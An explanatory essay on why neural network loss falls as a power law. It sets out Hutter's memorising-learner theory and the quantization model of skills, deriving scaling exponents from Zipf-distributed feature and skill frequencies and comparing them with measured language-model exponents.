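# Explaining neural scaling laws by long-tailed data: Hutter's learning curve theory and the quantization model

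## Power-law loss curves and long-tailed data

Neural scaling laws are empirical regularities in how a neural network's prediction error falls as the network gets more parameters, training data or training time. Over wide ranges, the error falls as a power of the resource. Researchers have found such curves for text, images and video, and for several kinds of network. There are several competing theories of why the curves have this shape.

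One family of theories explains power-law loss curves by the distribution of the training data. Some of what a network could learn from text comes up far more often than the rest. Nearly every sentence requires basic grammar, while almost none requires the name of a particular provincial governor. If training picks up the common things first, progress has to slow as only rarer ones remain. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) works this out for a learner that only memorises, and *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does so for networks that acquire separate skills one by one. To follow both derivations, a reader needs to know only what the loss measures, what a power law is, and how a long-tailed distribution behaves.

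### Loss and its floor

A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. If q is the probability it gave to the token that came next, the loss at that position is −ln q. The loss is 0.69 when q is 1/2, 4.6 when q is 1/100, and 0 when q is 1. The average loss over many tokens is the cross-entropy, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. This average is called the test loss when the model did not see the text in training. Some authors prefer the perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss.

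AI developers still rely on loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool and notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model only predicts text. OpenAI recently published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed set of held-out code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Their trend plots loss against calendar date rather than against a resource, as a scaling law would.

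No model can reduce the test loss to zero, because earlier text does not fully determine later text. If a story reports the toss of a fair coin, even a perfect predictor has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, on the word "heads". *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) defines the loss floor in the usual way, as the entropy of the process that generates the data. The cross-entropy is the sum of that entropy, which does not depend on the model, and a nonnegative penalty for differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Hutter notes that a class of models that cannot represent the true probabilities has a higher floor, because part of the penalty never goes away.

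If L is the test loss and L_inf is its floor, the excess loss L − L_inf is the part of the loss that learning can remove.

### The power law and its exponent

A scaling law has the form

L = L_inf + C·x^(−a)

where x is the resource, C a constant and a the exponent. The resource may be the number of parameters N, the number of training samples or tokens D, or the number of training steps S, and the exponents are then α_N, α_D and α_S. Taking logarithms gives

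log(L − L_inf) = log C − a·log x

so a plot of excess loss against the resource, with both axes logarithmic, is a straight line of slope −a. Each doubling of x multiplies the excess loss by the same factor, 2^(−a), however large x already is. Halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/a) times as much of the resource.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) made these curves famous with their measurements in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the tables that encode the vocabulary. The loss fell with exponent 0.076 in parameters when data was plentiful, 0.095 in data when the model was large and data was limited, and 0.050 in computing power when they divided the compute optimally. The parameter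 trend held over six orders of magnitude.

These exponents are very small. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about five percent, since 2^(−0.076) ≈ 0.95. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.076), or about 9,100, times as many parameters. The corresponding factor is about 1,500 for data and about a million for compute.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curves without a floor, as if L_inf were zero, so the quantity that halves is the entire loss. They noted that the trends must eventually level off because language has non-zero entropy, but they saw no sign of this in the range they studied. They guessed that the levelling might come at roughly 1.7 nats per token, based on the point where two of their fitted laws begin to contradict each other, but described the numbers behind that guess as highly uncertain.

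Later work put the floor in, and the exponents changed a great deal. In 2022 Hoffmann and co-authors trained over 400 models for what became known as the Chinchilla study and fitted a floor plus one power law in N and another in D. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of those runs from a published figure, reading each loss off the colour of its dot, and found that the original optimiser had stopped too early. Their refit is

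L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

where the original had a floor of 1.69 and exponents of 0.339 and 0.285. With an exponent of 0.348, about seven times as many parameters halve the part of the excess loss that depends on parameters. Seven is a long way from 9,100.

Much of that gap arises because a steep power law above a high floor can look, over a limited range, like a shallow power law with no floor. If we treat the total loss on the refitted curve, with unlimited data, as a power law with no floor, its apparent exponent is 0.14 between 10 million and 100 million parameters, 0.08 between 100 million and a billion (close to the 2020 figure), and 0.04 over the next factor of ten. This does not fully reconcile the two studies, which also differed in their text, their tuning and their way of counting parameters. Michaud and colleagues likewise estimated an exponent of 0.083 in parameters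 from the first six models of Pythia, an open family of language models. They left out the seventh and largest model, which did not fit the line.

Fitting the floor doesn't settle the matter, because nobody has trained a model far enough to see the loss go flat. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted two formulas to the same several hundred runs. The Chinchilla formula put the floor at 0.45 and the parameter exponent at 0.27. A formula that lets parameters and data interact, and that predicted held-out runs better, put the floor at 0.03, and its exponents multiply to about 0.13 for parameters when data are unlimited. Halving the excess loss takes 13 times the parameters under the first fit and about 200 times under the second. Videau and colleagues explain that the runs determine the total loss but not how it divides into a constant and a slowly shrinking part.

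Even with a single formula, curves that fit the data about equally well can extrapolate very differently. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) built an artificial example with two curves, both within one percent of the best possible fit, whose estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss far beyond the data differ 75-fold. On four published sets of real runs, curves that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's gave estimates that differed by factors of 14 to 146.

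This is a problem for a theory of the exponents, because an exponent near 0.08 and one near 0.3 need quite different explanations, and which one a fit gives depends on a loss floor that nobody has observed. I trust the claim that language-model exponents are well below 1/2 much more than any particular value.

### Why textbook statistics gives other numbers

Classical statistics also predicts power laws, but with larger exponents. Suppose the task is to learn a coin's bias p from D tosses. The natural estimate is the observed share of heads, and its typical distance from p is √(p(1−p)/D). If the loss grows in proportion to that distance, the excess loss falls as D^(−1/2). Excess cross-entropy is instead roughly proportional to the square of the distance when the distance is small, so its expected value is about 1/(2D), whatever the bias.

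Hutter notes that the central limit theorem gives the same two rates for virtually any model with a fixed, finite number of parameters, once there are more data than parameters. Adding parameters raises the constant factor but leaves the exponent at 1/2 or 1.

| Curve | Exponent | Growth in the resource that halves the excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Finite model, cross-entropy, data | 1 | 2 times |
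| Finite model, absolute error, data | 1/2 | 4 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, data | 0.366 | 6.7 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, parameters | 0.348 | 7.3 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, data (no floor) | 0.095 | about 1,500 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, parameters (no floor) | 0.076 | about 9,100 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, compute (no floor) | 0.050 | about 1,000,000 times |

With or without a floor, the measured data exponents are below 1/2. Hutter conjectured from this that any explanation must assume data of unbounded complexity, meaning that no finite set of parameters captures everything there is to learn. More tosses of a coin only refine the estimate of its bias, while more text keeps introducing facts that are new to the learner.

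### Zipf's law

How quickly new things turn up depends on how common they are. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf described the pattern for words in the first half of the twentieth century. Under the simplest form of Zipf's law, the k-th most common word occurs 1/k times as often as the most common one. In the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, so the law predicts about 35,000 occurrences of "of" and 23,300 of "and". The actual counts are 36,411 and 28,852. The match is rough for these top words, but the general pattern continues far down the list, to the thousands of words that occur only once.

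The general Zipf distribution gives the k-th most common item a probability proportional to

k^(−(α+1))

with α greater than zero. The parameter α sets how heavy the tail is: the smaller it is, the more of the total probability belongs to rare items. Simple word counts sit near the edge, at α close to 0. (At exactly 0 the probabilities of an endless list would not add up to a finite total.)

Learning depends on the combined probability of all items beyond rank n. This sum is roughly proportional to n^(−α), another power law, with the exponent lowered by one. With α = 1, the thousand most common items cover all but 0.06 percent of occurrences. With α = 0.1, the same thousand leave 47 percent uncovered, and a million items still leave 24 percent. In the second case, a learner would need about a thousand times as many items to halve the uncovered share, so it could keep making small, steady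 gains for a very long time.

### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Besides the exponent, a theory of scaling has to explain why some individual abilities seem to arrive abruptly even though the average loss falls smoothly. Smaller models fail at a task almost completely, and models above a certain size can do it. Researchers call these emergent abilities, but dispute how many of the jumps are real and how many come from the way a task is scored. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide qualitative changes, and compared it to the way steady economic growth hides the particular inventions behind it. Michaud and colleagues try to explain both the exponent and the abrupt abilities by supposing that the smooth curve is a sum of many small jumps.

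Suppose a skill helps on one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 nats to zero. A test of that skill would show a complete change, but the average loss over all tokens would fall by only 0.0005 nats. Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between training runs that differ only in their random starting point at about 0.02, so a single jump of this size would be invisible in the average. Thousands of these jumps at different points could plausibly add up to a loss curve that looks smooth.

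*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) rejects the long-tail explanation but describes it as the mainstream view. According to this explanation, a network learns common things first because they come up most often in training. The rarer things it has not yet learned still add to the loss whenever they appear. If the frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, the total probability of the unlearned things shrinks as a power of the number already learned, and the excess loss shrinks with it.

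## Hutter's memorising learner

Hutter looked for the simplest model whose error falls as a power law with an exponent other than the standard 1/2 or 1. His learner has no parameters to adjust. It only memorises and never generalises, so its error depends entirely on which inputs have already appeared in the data.

### The model

Each training sample pairs a feature with its label. A feature is a discrete item, such as a word, and the model has infinitely many, numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each sample contains feature i with probability θ_i, independently of the other samples. The label can be anything that depends only on the feature, such as whether a word is a noun. Labels have no noise, so a feature has the same label every time.

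The learner stores every pair of feature and label in a table. When it has to label a feature that is in the table, it repeats the stored label and is right. Otherwise it has no answer, which Hutter counts as one error. For example, after training on the five words "the cat saw the dog", the learner can label four different words. It gets "dog" right and makes an error on "bird", however many other animals are in the table.

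An error on feature i requires two things. The feature must be missing from all D training samples, which has probability (1−θ_i)^D, and it must then turn up as the next one, which has probability θ_i. Adding over all features gives the expected error:

E(D) = Σ θ_i (1−θ_i)^D

This is exact and holds for any set of frequencies. The rest of the theory is about how the sum behaves as D grows.

### From the sum to a power law

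When θ is small, (1−θ)^D is close to e^(−Dθ). The approximation is poor only for common features, which add little to the expected error because the learner has almost certainly seen them already.

There is a quick way to get the exponent. A feature much more common than 1/D has probably appeared several times in D samples, and one much rarer than 1/D has probably not appeared at all. Suppose the frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, θ_i ≈ α·i^(−(α+1)). They drop to 1/D at about rank k = (αD)^(1/(1+α)). The features beyond rank k have a combined probability of about k^(−α), and that is roughly the error. Substituting for k gives an error proportional to D^(−α/(1+α)), so

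α_D = α/(1+α)

Hutter's own derivation replaces the sum with an integral, which also yields the constant in front. Let f(x) be a smooth decreasing curve through the frequencies, so that f(i) = θ_i. Then

E(D) ≈ ∫ f(x) e^(−D·f(x)) dx = ∫ u e^(−Du) / |f′(f⁻¹(u))| du

The second form changes the variable from rank x to frequency u, and 1/|f′| is the number of features per unit of frequency. For Zipf frequencies that number is proportional to u^(−(α+2)/(α+1)). Setting v = Du takes every D out of the integral as a single factor, D^(−α/(1+α)), and what remains is a constant:

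E(D) ≈ c·D^(−α/(1+α)), with c = α^(1/(1+α)) · Γ(α/(1+α)) / (1+α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The constant is between about 0.89 and 1.21 for every α up to 1. Hutter shows that replacing the sum with the integral changes the result by at most about 0.37/D when D is large, which is negligible compared with a power law that falls more slowly than 1/D.

Some later papers misstate the exponent. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) gives it as 1/(1+α) instead of α/(1+α) in a short review of Hutter's model, although the paper's own results do not depend on it. The two formulas agree at α = 1, so the error is easy to miss. At α = 0.1 the wrong formula gives 0.91 instead of 0.09, which would mean that a heavier tail makes learning faster. In Hutter's model, 1/(1+α) is the exponent with which the number of different features in the table grows.

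### Which features matter at a given D

Hutter explains the result by saying that features with a frequency near 1/D dominate the error. Individually, these features do contribute the most. A feature with frequency θ contributes θe^(−Dθ), which peaks at 0.37/D when θ = 1/D. A feature ten times as common as that contributes only 0.0005/D, because the learner has almost certainly memorised it. A feature a tenth as common contributes 0.09/D, because it seldom appears in the test.

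But there are many more rare features than common ones, and together they can contribute more error than those near 1/D. For α = 1, the integral shows that 84 percent of the error comes from features rarer than 1/D. For α = 0.1, more than half comes from features rarer than 1/(1000·D). Hutter is more careful in his appendix, where he places most of the integral at frequencies of 1/D or below.

In both cases, over 90 percent of the error that the next few samples remove comes from features with frequencies between 1/(10·D) and 10/D. The learner has already memorised the more common features, and the next few samples will contain hardly any of the rarer ones. As D grows, this band shifts towards rarer features.

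### A moderate tail and a heavy one

With α = 1, the i-th frequency could be 1/(i(i+1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. The expected error is then about 0.886/√D, or 8.9 percent after 100 samples and 0.89 percent after 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as much data. The constant depends on the details of the distribution. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, derives the same law with a general constant, and for a pure inverse-square distribution the formula gives about 0.69/√D, with the same exponent of 1/2.

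With α = 0.1 the exponent is 1/11 and the error is about 1.18·D^(−1/11). The error is 63 percent after a thousand samples, 34 percent after a million and 18 percent after a billion. Halving the error takes 2^11, or about 2,000, times as much data. Hutter fitted power laws to the exact learning curves for both values of α, and the fitted exponents were close to 1/2 and 1/11. The fits were poor only at very small D, below about 4 samples in the first case and 30 in the second.

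Solving the formula for α gives α = α_D/(1−α_D), which shows how heavy the tail would have to be to produce a measured exponent α_D. The data exponent of 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues reported requires α ≈ 0.10, and the 0.366 that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, with a loss floor, requires α ≈ 0.58. The model can fit both because every exponent between 0 and 1 corresponds to some α. Matching a measured exponent is therefore evidence for the model only if someone has measured α separately.

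### Distributions that give other curves

Most distributions do not lead to exponents like those of language models.

| Feature frequencies | Expected error | Extra data that halves it |
|---|---|---|
| m equally common features | e^(−D/m) | about 0.69·m more samples, at any stage |
| Zipf, α = 0.1 | 1.18·D^(−1/11) | about 2,000 times as much |
| Zipf, α = 1 | 0.886·D^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| Exponential, θ_i ∝ e^(−γi) | about 1/(γD) | twice as much |
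| Infinitely many features, faster than exponential | uneven, repeatedly of order 1/D | no fixed factor |

With 1,000 equally common features, the error is 37 percent after 1,000 samples and 0.005 percent after 10,000, because there is no tail of rarer features to slow the learner down. If the number of features is finite but their frequencies differ, the error is a sum of exponentials. The terms for common features shrink fastest, so the error eventually falls exponentially at a rate set by the rarest features.

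Exponentially falling frequencies produce a power law with an exponent of 1. Frequencies that fall faster, such as θ_i ∝ e^(−γi²), no longer give a smooth curve, but whenever D reaches 1/θ_i for some feature, that feature alone contributes about 0.37/D to the error, so the error keeps returning to the order of 1/D. Hutter concludes that power laws are in a weak sense universal when the number of features is infinite, but mostly with an exponent of 1, which does not help explain neural networks. Exponents below 1 need a heavier tail, such as that of Zipf's law.

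The data must also contain that tail. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, took Hutter's learner and trained it on samples that include only the k most common features, while testing it on the full distribution. Text generated by another language model might lack rare items in this way. Up to constants, the error becomes

D^(−α/(1+α)) + k^(−α)

The second term does not shrink with more data. With α = 1 and k = 1,000, the error levels off at around 0.1 percent after roughly a million samples. Including a small share of real data eventually ends the plateau, because the learner picks up the missing features from that share alone. Dohmatob and colleagues saw a similar plateau in a transformer that learned to compute greatest common divisors from an earlier model's output.

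### Undiscovered species

Hutter notes that his model is formally the same as one the statistician Anne Chao used in 1981 to estimate the probability of discovering a new species. This is the probability that, after a naturalist has caught D animals, the next one belongs to a species not yet caught. Clayton and Frees (1986), in *Nonparametric Estimation of the Probability of Discovering a New Species*, write it as exactly the sum above. Chao wanted to estimate the probability without knowing how common each species is, whereas Hutter assumes the frequencies and asks how the probability falls as D grows.

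Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the total probability of all unseen items. In *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014) study how far the missing mass strays from its average, using older formulas by the mathematician Samuel Karlin that already contain the power law. They also analyse a simple estimate by I. J. Good and Alan Turing, which is the number of items that have appeared exactly once, divided by D. If 300 words have appeared once each in a sample of 10,000, the chance that the next word is new is about 3 percent. One could therefore estimate the memorising learner's error without test data.

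Novikov reports that researchers studying debugging, assembly and repair work arrived independently at the exponent α/(1+α). He also shows that quite different mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, and argues that a learning curve alone is therefore weak evidence about a system's internal workings.

### How noisy the curve is

E(D) is an average over infinitely many runs. In a single run, each prediction is either right or wrong, so a plot of the individual errors is a scatter of zeros and ones. If the expected error is μ, the standard deviation of one prediction's error is √(μ(1−μ)), which is far larger than μ when μ is small. With α = 1 and D = 10,000, μ is 0.009 and the standard deviation is 0.094. Averaging over runs would reveal the curve only if there were many more than 1/μ of them. In this example 1/μ is about 110, and it rises as learning goes on.

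Hutter's remedy is to use the running average, which is the share of errors among all predictions so far when the learner predicts each label before storing it. Every error is the first appearance of some feature, so the running average equals the number of different features seen divided by D. For Zipf data it falls with the same exponent as the error, but with a larger constant (twice as large for α = 1). Its standard deviation relative to its mean shrinks as D^(−1/(2+2α)). With α = 1 and D = 10,000 this is about 5 percent, so one run is enough to show the power law. Hutter proves that the relative noise in the running average goes to zero for any set of frequencies.

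Developers usually test a trained network on many held-out examples, which also averages out the noise of single predictions. In Hutter's model, the error on a very large test set equals the missing mass for that training set. The formulas in Ben-Hamou and colleagues imply that this error's relative spread between training sets shrinks at the same rate as the running average's, and is about 6 percent in the same example.

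### Noisy labels and other losses

Real labels can be inconsistent, as when the same word is a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. Hutter extends the model to two possible labels, 0 and 1, where feature i has label 1 with probability γ_i. The learner predicts the fraction of ones among the labels it has observed for that feature, and the loss is the squared difference between this fraction and the true label. The expected loss for feature i cannot fall below γ_i(1−γ_i).

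The excess loss above the floor has two sources. Unseen features contribute as before, and features in the table contribute because their observed share differs somewhat from the true γ_i. A feature with frequency θ_i has appeared about Dθ_i times, so its expected squared error is about γ_i(1−γ_i)/(Dθ_i). It comes up in a fraction θ_i of predictions, so it adds about γ_i(1−γ_i)/D to the average loss, however common it is. If all features are equally noisy, the features in the table together add about γ(1−γ) times their number divided by D. Their number divided by D is the running average from the noise-free model, so for Zipf data this loss falls with the same exponent as the loss from unseen features, and α_D is unchanged.

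Noise does rule out faster learning. Even with finitely many features, the excess squared loss falls as 1/D, as it does when estimating a coin's bias, rather than exponentially. Absolute error has an extra term in D^(−1/2), which dominates when α is above 1. The term is negligible when α is below 1, the range that corresponds to the small exponents of language models.

Without noise, changing the loss only multiplies E(D) by a constant, because the learner loses nothing on features it has seen and a fixed average amount on those it has not. For classification error, the constant is 1−1/K if the learner guesses uniformly among K labels. For cross-entropy, it is ln K nats if the learner gives each label equal probability.

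### A check on English text

Hutter made one comparison with real data. He took the first 20,469 words of "book1", a file in the Calgary Corpus, which is a standard collection for testing compression programs. He used the relative frequency of each word as its θ_i. The resulting curve applies to any task in which the label depends only on the word.

The word frequencies were very close to a Zipf distribution with α near 0, and a power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well up to about 1,000 samples. At larger D the true error fell faster than the fitted line because the list of words is finite. More than half of the distinct words occur exactly once, so they all have the same frequency, 1/20,469, and no word is rarer. Once the learner knows most of the other words, only this group is left, and the error falls exponentially. A longer text would contain more rare words, so the break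 would come at a larger D. The error drops faster than a power law here because the tail ends in both the training and test data. In the experiment of Dohmatob and colleagues, the rare features were still in the test data, so the error levelled off.

This is a weak test of the theory. It shows that an imperfect, finite Zipf distribution still gives something like a power law over a limited range, but it involves no neural network. It also can't be used to check the relation between α and α_D. The formula gives an exponent of zero at α = 0, so the slope Hutter fitted reflects the word list and the range of D as much as α.

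### What each assumption buys

With "book1", the error eventually collapses, but an infinite supply of features prevents this. The power law and the value of α come from the Zipf distribution, which Hutter takes from observation and does not explain. The model therefore derives a power law for the error from a power law for feature frequencies.

The formula is exact when samples are independent, because the probability of missing a feature in all D draws is then a product. Words in real text cluster, however. A character's name may appear fifty times in one novel and in no other book, so a sample of books would be less likely to include it than if those fifty occurrences were independent draws. Because the labels are noise-free, the learner needs to see a feature only once to know it permanently. The quantization model relaxes this assumption by requiring at least τ examples.

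The assumption that nothing generalises makes the features separate, so their errors can be summed, but it is also the least realistic assumption. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, object that a theory based on memorising cannot explain how generalisation improves. Hutter suggests a partial solution. If all possible inputs could be divided into cells of similar cases, and the learner treated every case in a cell alike, each cell would act as one feature and the analysis would nearly carry over. But the division would have to be fixed in advance, and Hutter thinks it more plausible that a real learner's cells change as it gets more data, which would alter the scaling.

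Hutter's learner has unlimited memory, so the model isolates the effect of data from that of model size and cannot predict α_N. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) limits the size of a related model by giving it an embedding of fixed width, and Dohmatob and colleagues also extend their analysis to a learner with limited memory. Hutter's model extends more easily to the number of training steps, S. Hutter notes that when a learner uses each sample only once, S is proportional to D at a fixed batch size, so the learning curves for S and D have the same shape.

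Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", though he believes it captures at least one true reason why error falls as a power law in the amount of data. He left open whether the model can predict anything about neural networks, and whether the relation α_D = α/(1+α) holds more widely or is an artefact of his assumptions. Cagnetta and colleagues have since found this relation in networks that classify data built from nested rules, but not in networks that predict the next token of such data.

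## How loss depends on the number of skills learned in the quanta model

In Hutter's model, what the learner stores about one word doesn't help it with any other word. Michaud and colleagues keep the long-tailed distribution but apply it to skills instead of inputs. They call these skills quanta, after Max Planck's 1900 assumption that energy comes in discrete chunks. Each quantum is an indivisible module that might retrieve a fact, run an algorithm or supply some other basic ability. Learning a skill is a form of generalisation, because a network that can add will complete "2534 + 7261 =" even if that sum never appeared in its training data.

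Nanda and Lieberum (2022) proposed a forerunner of this idea in *A mechanistic interpretability analysis of grokking*. They trained small transformers on artificial tasks such as modular addition. The loss stayed on a plateau, dropped quickly and then levelled off, a pattern they call a phase change. In one task the network had to learn ten separate rules, and each rule had its own phase change. They guessed that a large model contains many circuits, groups of weights that together carry out one computation, and that these form at different times. The large model's smooth loss curve would then be the sum of many tiny phase changes, and scaling laws might follow from the statistics of the circuits. They labelled this as speculation and left the statistics open. Michaud and colleagues specify these statistics and credit Nanda's conjecture as a strong influence.

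### The three hypotheses

Michaud and colleagues assume that many prediction problems break down into a countable set of quanta. A network has either learned a given quantum or not, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also assumes that some quanta reduce the loss more than others. Ordering them from the largest reduction to the smallest gives the quanta sequence. An optimally trained network should learn the quanta in this order, because doing so gives the lowest loss for any number of quanta learned.

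The quanta model's remaining hypothesis is that the frequencies with which skills are used follow a power law. Michaud called this the "extra ingredient" when presenting the work in 2023. Without it, the other hypotheses imply only that larger networks learn more skills, and loss could fall along a curve of almost any shape.

Learning the quanta in a fixed order simplifies the problem. A string of bits can describe what a network knows, with a 1 for each quantum it has learned and a 0 for each one it has not. A hundred quanta allow about 10^30 strings. If networks always learn the quanta in sequence, only 101 of these can occur, each a run of ones followed by zeros, and the number of ones, n, determines the loss.

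### From use frequencies to loss

Let the k-th quantum have use frequency

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, so that the frequencies add up to 1. Suppose that every prediction is monogenic, so it depends on a single quantum. The average loss on the predictions that depend on a quantum is b before the network learns it and a afterwards, with the same a and b for all quanta. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has the loss

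L_n = a·(p_1 + … + p_n) + b·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The two brackets add up to 1, so this is the same as

L_n = a + (b − a)·Σ_(k>n) p_k

The loss tends to a as n grows, so a is the floor L_inf. The excess loss is b − a times the share of predictions whose quantum the network has not learned. Replacing the sum with an integral gives that share:

Σ_(k>n) p_k ≈ (1/ζ(α+1)) · ∫_n^∞ k^(−(α+1)) dk = n^(−α) / (α·ζ(α+1))

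and therefore

L_n ≈ L_inf + C·n^(−α), with C = (b − a) / (α·ζ(α+1))

The integral is the only approximation. The exponent of the excess loss is α, one less than that of the frequencies.

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam et al., 2024) reaches the same result by looking at one skill at a time. If a network has fully learned all the more common skills, learning skill k removes about α/k of the remaining excess loss. Shrinking by this fraction at each step makes the excess loss fall as k^(−α). The curve looks smooth because each later skill removes a smaller fraction. With α = 1, the tenth skill removes almost 10% of the remaining excess loss, but the ten-thousandth removes only 0.01%.

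The table shows the share of predictions whose quantum is still unlearned for α = 1 and for α = 0.083, the value that the parameter exponent of the Pythia models implies.

| Quanta learned | Unlearned share, α = 1 | Unlearned share, α = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 92% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00006% | 30% |

If the loss on a prediction is 5 nats before the network learns the quantum that the prediction needs and 1 nat afterward, a network with α = 1 has an average loss of 1.23 nats after learning 10 quanta and 1.02 after 100. With α = 0.083, the average loss is 4.1 nats after 10 quanta and 3.6 after 100. At this smaller α, learning ten times as many quanta reduces the loss above the 1-nat minimum by about 17 percent, and halving that excess takes about 4,200 times as many.

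### When some skills save more than others

The derivation gives every quantum the same a and b. In an appendix, Michaud and colleagues let these values vary with k. In one variant, each quantum is the ability to predict one particular token. A network without that quantum guesses from overall token frequencies and gives the token probability p_k, so its loss on that token is −ln p_k. Once the network has the quantum, that loss is zero. Learning a rare quantum therefore reduces the loss per use by more than learning a common one, because p_k is smaller for a rare token.

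Since −ln p_k equals (α+1)·ln k + ln ζ(α+1), the sum over the unlearned quanta now contains a term in k^(−(α+1))·ln k. Its integral from n onwards is n^(−α)·(ln n/α + 1/α²), and this is where the logarithm comes in:

L_n ≈ n^(−α)·(A + B·ln n)

with B = (α+1)/(α·ζ(α+1)) and A = (1 + α + α·ln ζ(α+1))/(α²·ζ(α+1)). For α = 1 the loss falls from 0.42 nats after 10 quanta to 0.071 after 100. That is a factor of 5.9, whereas equal savings would give 9.6.

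Michaud and colleagues say the correction is small and can be ignored for very large n. The slope on a log-log plot does approach α, but extremely slowly when the tail is heavy. With α = 0.083, the apparent exponent is 0.036 after a thousand quanta and only 0.048 after a million. A slope of 0.083 measured at a million quanta would imply an α of about 0.125, 50% larger than the measured slope.

In the other variant, the loss without the quantum is again −ln p_k, but learning multiplies the probability of the right token by a fixed factor c. Each use of the quantum then lowers the loss by ln c nats, however rare the quantum is, so the excess loss is a power law with no logarithm. Because no probability can exceed 1, c can be at most 1.64 for α = 1 and 12.6 for α = 0.083.

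The losses a_k and b_k may differ between quanta without changing the exponent α, as long as the saving b_k − a_k does not depend on rank. If the saving per use grew as k^γ, with γ smaller than α, the exponent would be α − γ. For α = 0.083, γ = 0.04 would roughly halve the exponent. Random variation in the savings that is unrelated to rank changes only the constant factor, unless the variation is extreme.

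Unequal savings also mean that a more frequently used skill isn't always more useful. A skill that saves 5 nats on one token in 10,000 lowers the average loss more than a skill that saves 1 nat on one token in 5,000. In *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks*, Gokhale (2023) defines the usefulness of a quantum as the total reduction in error it brings and argues that this explains why less useful quanta are also less common, but that follows only if quanta save similar amounts per use.

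### Which assumptions the power law needs

Michaud and colleagues say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. The model's explanation of abrupt abilities depends on it, but the exponent hardly does. Suppose that a network learns each skill gradually and, at stage n, has gained only the fraction n/(n+k) of the reduction in loss that skill k can provide. That fraction is half at n = k and about 91 percent at n = 10k. For α below 1, the excess loss still falls as n^(−α), with a constant πα/sin(πα) times as large. At α = 0.083 that factor is 1.01, so one could not tell from the loss curve whether the skills were learned suddenly or gradually. (With α above 1, the slow final stage of each skill would dominate, and the exponent would be 1.) Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, similarly found that the spread of learning times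 in language models shapes the loss curve much more than the form of each token's drop.

Monogenic predictions simplify the derivation but are not required. Suppose that a prediction can draw on several quanta, and that each quantum lowers the loss by a fixed number of nats wherever it helps. The use frequencies then overlap and need not add up to 1, but learning quantum k still lowers the average loss by p_k times that number, so the sum over unlearned quanta is the same as before. The derivation does require these reductions to be additive. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises this assumption because treating skills as independent, additive contributions leaves out how they build on one another.

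Loss falls more slowly at first if each prediction needs several quanta at once. Suppose a prediction needs five, drawn independently from the Zipf distribution with α = 0.083, and having only four doesn't help. A network with a thousand quanta would then fail on 98 percent of predictions, and one with a million would fail on 84 percent. If each prediction needed only one quantum, they would fail on 54 and 30 percent. The exponent eventually returns to α, because once the unlearned share is small, the chance of lacking at least one of five quanta is close to five times that share. But the unlearned share would not fall to 2 percent until the network had learned about 10^20 quanta.

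Gokhale argues that the theory doesn't need strict order, and that a weaker version with occasional disruptions should be enough. How much a disruption matters depends on where in the order it occurs. With α = 1, a network that has learned all of the first 100 quanta has an unlearned share of 0.60 percent. The share rises to 0.63 percent if only number 50 is missing, and to 61 percent if only number 1 is missing.

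Hutter's learner doesn't learn features strictly in order of frequency, because it stores whichever ones appear in its data. If the i-th most common feature has frequency 1/(i(i+1)), the learner has stored about 177 features after 10,000 samples, and its expected error is 0.89 percent. If it had stored the 177 most common features instead, its error would be 0.56 percent. As the number of samples grows, the ratio of these two errors approaches π/2, so the imperfect order multiplies the error by a constant but doesn't change the exponent of the power law. With a completely random order, there would be no power law. The excess loss would on average fall linearly with the number of quanta learned, so if there were a million quanta, a network would have to learn half a million of them to halve its initial excess loss.

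Power-law frequencies are the only assumption essential to this result. If all quanta are equally common, the loss falls linearly in n. If each quantum is half as common as the one before, the excess loss falls exponentially in n, and ten more quanta reduce it about a thousandfold. For frequencies of this second kind, Hutter found a power law with exponent 1 in the amount of data rather than in n, because each further feature takes twice as many samples to find.

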